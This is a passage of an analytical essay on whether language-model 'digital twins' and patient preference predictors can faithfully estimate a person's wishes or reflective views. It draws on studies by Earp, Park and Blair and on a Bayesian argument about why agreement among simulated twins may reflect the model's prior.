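In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer critics who raised earlier versions of this worry. The paper appeared a month before Marchegiani's article. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss prototype, had warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the view most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite one. Earp's team calls this an "addressable technical problem". Developers can choose how many layers of the network to retrain and how often to repeat the patient's texts, and both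 choices affect how strongly the model follows those texts. Only testing can show which choices work, so Earp's team quotes another commentator's advice to build the tool and find out.

More repetition can help if the model isn't using the patient's view, but only if that view is in the texts. As with the twins that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned, a P4 trained more heavily on S's holiday emails might sound more like her and depart further from the average answer without being any closer to what she would have chosen.

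Earp and colleagues also cite the earlier version of Park's study and suggest that an accuracy of "something like 85%" would be much better than most relatives achieve. But that 85% can't be compared with the 68% for relatives, because it is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. The relatives' figure is the plain percentage of correct predictions, mostly about whether a patient would accept a treatment.

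Marchegiani also objects to this evidence because Park's team put the interview in the prompt instead of training the model on it. That is still true of the main results. The team later fine-tuned a smaller model, but it learned from other people's answers, whereas a P4 would have only one person's texts, which usually don't answer the question at hand.

The proponents' best argument is comparative. Nobody can check what S would have chosen, relatives often guess wrong, and some patients have no relatives. Earp's team therefore argues that we should pursue "the best available approximations" and compare them with one another. They would give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide, including some who are close to losing that ability, and score each method by how well it predicts their answers.

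This argument doesn't depend on where the prediction comes from. A guess based entirely on other people can still be the best one available, as the 1% rule shows. The comparison therefore has to include such rules, and being more accurate than relatives isn't enough to justify calling a P4 personal. If a P4 does no better than a survey of similar patients, the survey is the better tool because everyone can see that it is based on other people.

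### Who settles the woman's view

The woman's case differs from S's in two ways. S presumably had wishes that bore on her treatment, even if nobody recorded them, whereas the woman has never thought about insects. The woman can also still think about them herself. People who agree about S could therefore disagree about the woman, and they could take roughly three positions.

The first view is that a completed prediction is the best available estimate of her reflective view and should get as much weight as its accuracy justifies. This is the proponents' argument applied to a new subject, and it is most plausible when someone has to decide and can't ask her. Suppose she dies and leaves money to whichever cause she would have favoured after a month of study. Her executor has to choose a cause, and refusing to estimate her view would not make the choice fairer to her.

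The executor can accept this position without using her twin. On present evidence, the average conclusion of a hundred people who had studied the question would probably be at least as accurate as the twin's. The executor could reasonably spend the money on that basis, but should say that it was a guess from other people's conclusions and should not present it as what she wanted.

According to the second position, there may be nothing to estimate. If her conclusion depends on whether she reads about pain in bees or the sceptical philosopher first, her dispositions don't determine the outcome. Someone who holds the first position can answer that the model should predict a probability that she will care about insects, say 50%. But that probability depends on how likely each reading list is. If an animal charity supplies the books, the probability might be 80%, and if a pesticide company does,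 30%. Nothing about her determines which list to assume. A single confident answer is then a choice made for her, and it comes from the model's training and whoever wrote the prompt.

This argument might also rule out ordinary predictions, which depend on circumstances too. What S would have said about tube feeding might have depended on how the doctor described it, and many people change their answers when researchers repeat such questions later, yet we don't conclude that patients have no wishes. The sensible version of the second position allows for degrees. The woman has a reflective view in every sense that matters if she would reach the same conclusion after 95 of 100 different months, but not if her conclusions would split evenly. We can't learn from simulated months which case she is in.

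The third position is that authority comes from a process of reflection that the person chooses and carries out. It has support in the medical debate, where Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that advance directives are "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". By writing one, a patient decides something, as she does when she signs a contract. A prediction that she would have signed isn't a signature, even if it is certain to be right. This argument does not depend on how much the model's prior contributes, since it would apply equally to a perfect prediction drawn entirely from her record.

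On a stronger version of this position, the woman may have no reflective view for anyone to report until she has worked out what she thinks, and how she does that is also up to her. She might want to visit a cricket farm, argue with her brother, or stop after a week because she finds the subject tedious. A model that predicts her conclusion directly has to assume a procedure she never chose. Even an extremely capable AI would have to predict the result of the procedure she would pick, and if the reflection lasted most of a lifetime, it might have to simulate that life in detail. Some people think such a simulation could matter morally in its own right. One reply is that an AI serving her present wishes would notice that she wants to do the reflecting herself, and would let her.

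The third position gives no guidance about S or the executor. It also must account for reflection that goes badly. People read one-sided material, get tired, and defend whatever they said first. Ben Schwan, a critic of the P4, asked whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that fits her deeper values, and Earp's team chose the second. If a patient's terror of needles would make her refuse a drug she needs, they don't want the P4 to repeat the refusal. Idealized adviser theories similarly correct for mistakes.

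But then someone has to decide which of her reactions express her values and which are like the fear of needles. If she reads about bees in pain and feels nothing, that could be a considered judgement or a failure of imagination. Her record doesn't show which, so the model would have to sort her reactions by its own standards. The proposed tests wouldn't reveal a mistake, because they score predictions against what people say they would choose, and those choices may reflect the fears the P4 is supposed to set aside.

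For a living person with time to think, the third position seems the strongest. A prediction is the best estimate only when nothing better is available, and here the woman can think the question through and give her own answer.

### Helping someone reflect

A language model can also help her do this. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that questions people about their values before it predicts their judgements. The paper starts from research suggesting that people in unfamiliar situations often construct their preferences as they think, rather than simply recalling them.

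In their first study, 21 participants watched a simple simulated world in which agents pick apples in orchards that belong to different agents. Each participant had to decide what counts as respectful behaviour. The dialogue worked like this:

1. The system sorts recorded episodes into clusters and shows the participant one typical episode from each.
2. The participant judges whether the agent was respectful in each episode and explains why.
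3. A language model suggests which features the participant seems to be relying on, and others that they might consider.
4. The participant accepts or rejects the suggestions, with reasons, and can revise their idea of respect.
5. The system finds a new episode that it is unsure about and asks the participant to judge that one too.

In the last step, the language model gives each episode a probability of being respectful and a probability of being disrespectful by this person's standards. Its uncertainty is:

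U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

An episode with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system asks the participant about the first because the answer will be more informative.

Afterwards, participants labelled 50 new episodes, and the language model predicted their labels from the dialogue. A second study used the same method with nine people, on a self-driving car's choices in moral dilemmas. Across the studies, predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version that collected judgements and explanations but didn't ask the reflective questions.

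So the system still predicts, but from reasoning the person has just done about the same subject. The studies were small, recruited their participants from one university, and used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. They also can't show that the dialogue improved anyone's views. It may have given the model more information, or led participants to adopt the model's suggestions, which would make their later answers easier to predict.

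The model prior can therefore also enter here through the features the model suggests. If the model always asks about pain and never about the farmer's income, it will steer people. But participants can see and reject each suggestion, which nobody can do with the steps inside a twin's answer. For insects, the system might show the woman cases involving a boiled cricket, a sprayed field and a wasp in a child's bedroom, then suggest that she seems to care about pain but not about how many insects are affected. She could reply that she had never thought about the number, and then consider whether it matters to her.

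### When simulated people agree

Some questions concern what people in general would conclude. Yudkowsky's proposal, for example, depends on how far people's extrapolated wishes agree. Someone might test for agreement by giving a model records of a thousand people and having it simulate a month of reflection for each. If 950 of the simulations end with the conclusion that insects matter, human views seem to converge.

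Agreement among the thousand predictions might reflect agreement among the people, but the same model completed all of them. If the records contain little about insects, each twin's answer is mostly the model's prior, as in the earlier illustration, where two people with thin records both ended up close to 62. People can similarly project their own wishes onto relatives. Suppose a doctor asks a man what each of his twenty relatives would want, and he assumes they all want what he wants. The doctor learns what the man wants from his twenty matching answers, but very little about whether the family agrees.

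How much the agreement should change our minds depends on how often twins agree when people would not. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that people would converge after a month of study or stay divided, and that twins nearly always agree, 95% of the time, if people would converge. By Bayes' rule:

P(people converge | twins agree) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

Here q is the chance that the twins agree when people would stay divided. If q is 0.1, agreement among the twins raises the probability of convergence from 50% to about 90%. If q is 0.8, the probability rises only to 54%. Adding more twins from the same model doesn't lower q.

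Nobody has measured q for reflective views, but evidence on ordinary views suggests it is high. The simulated Koreans were sometimes unanimous where real respondents were divided, and simulated groups that started evenly split usually ended up on one side, even when their members didn't hear one another. Running several models would help somewhat, but they may share a prior.

A researcher can look for agreement that the prior doesn't explain. If the empty-persona run also ends, after a month of study, with the conclusion that insects matter, the thousand twins have added almost nothing to that result. Agreement would be more interesting if the empty-persona run leaned towards concern while the twins of farmers, campaigners and everyone else agreed on indifference, since something in the records would then have changed their answers. Even that agreement might reflect a shared feature of the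 records, such as their format.

Disagreement among the twins isn't reliable evidence of human disagreement either. Post-trained models can exaggerate the differences between groups, as they did in the Pew study, so simulated liberals and conservatives could disagree about insects even when a month of reading would have led real ones to agree.
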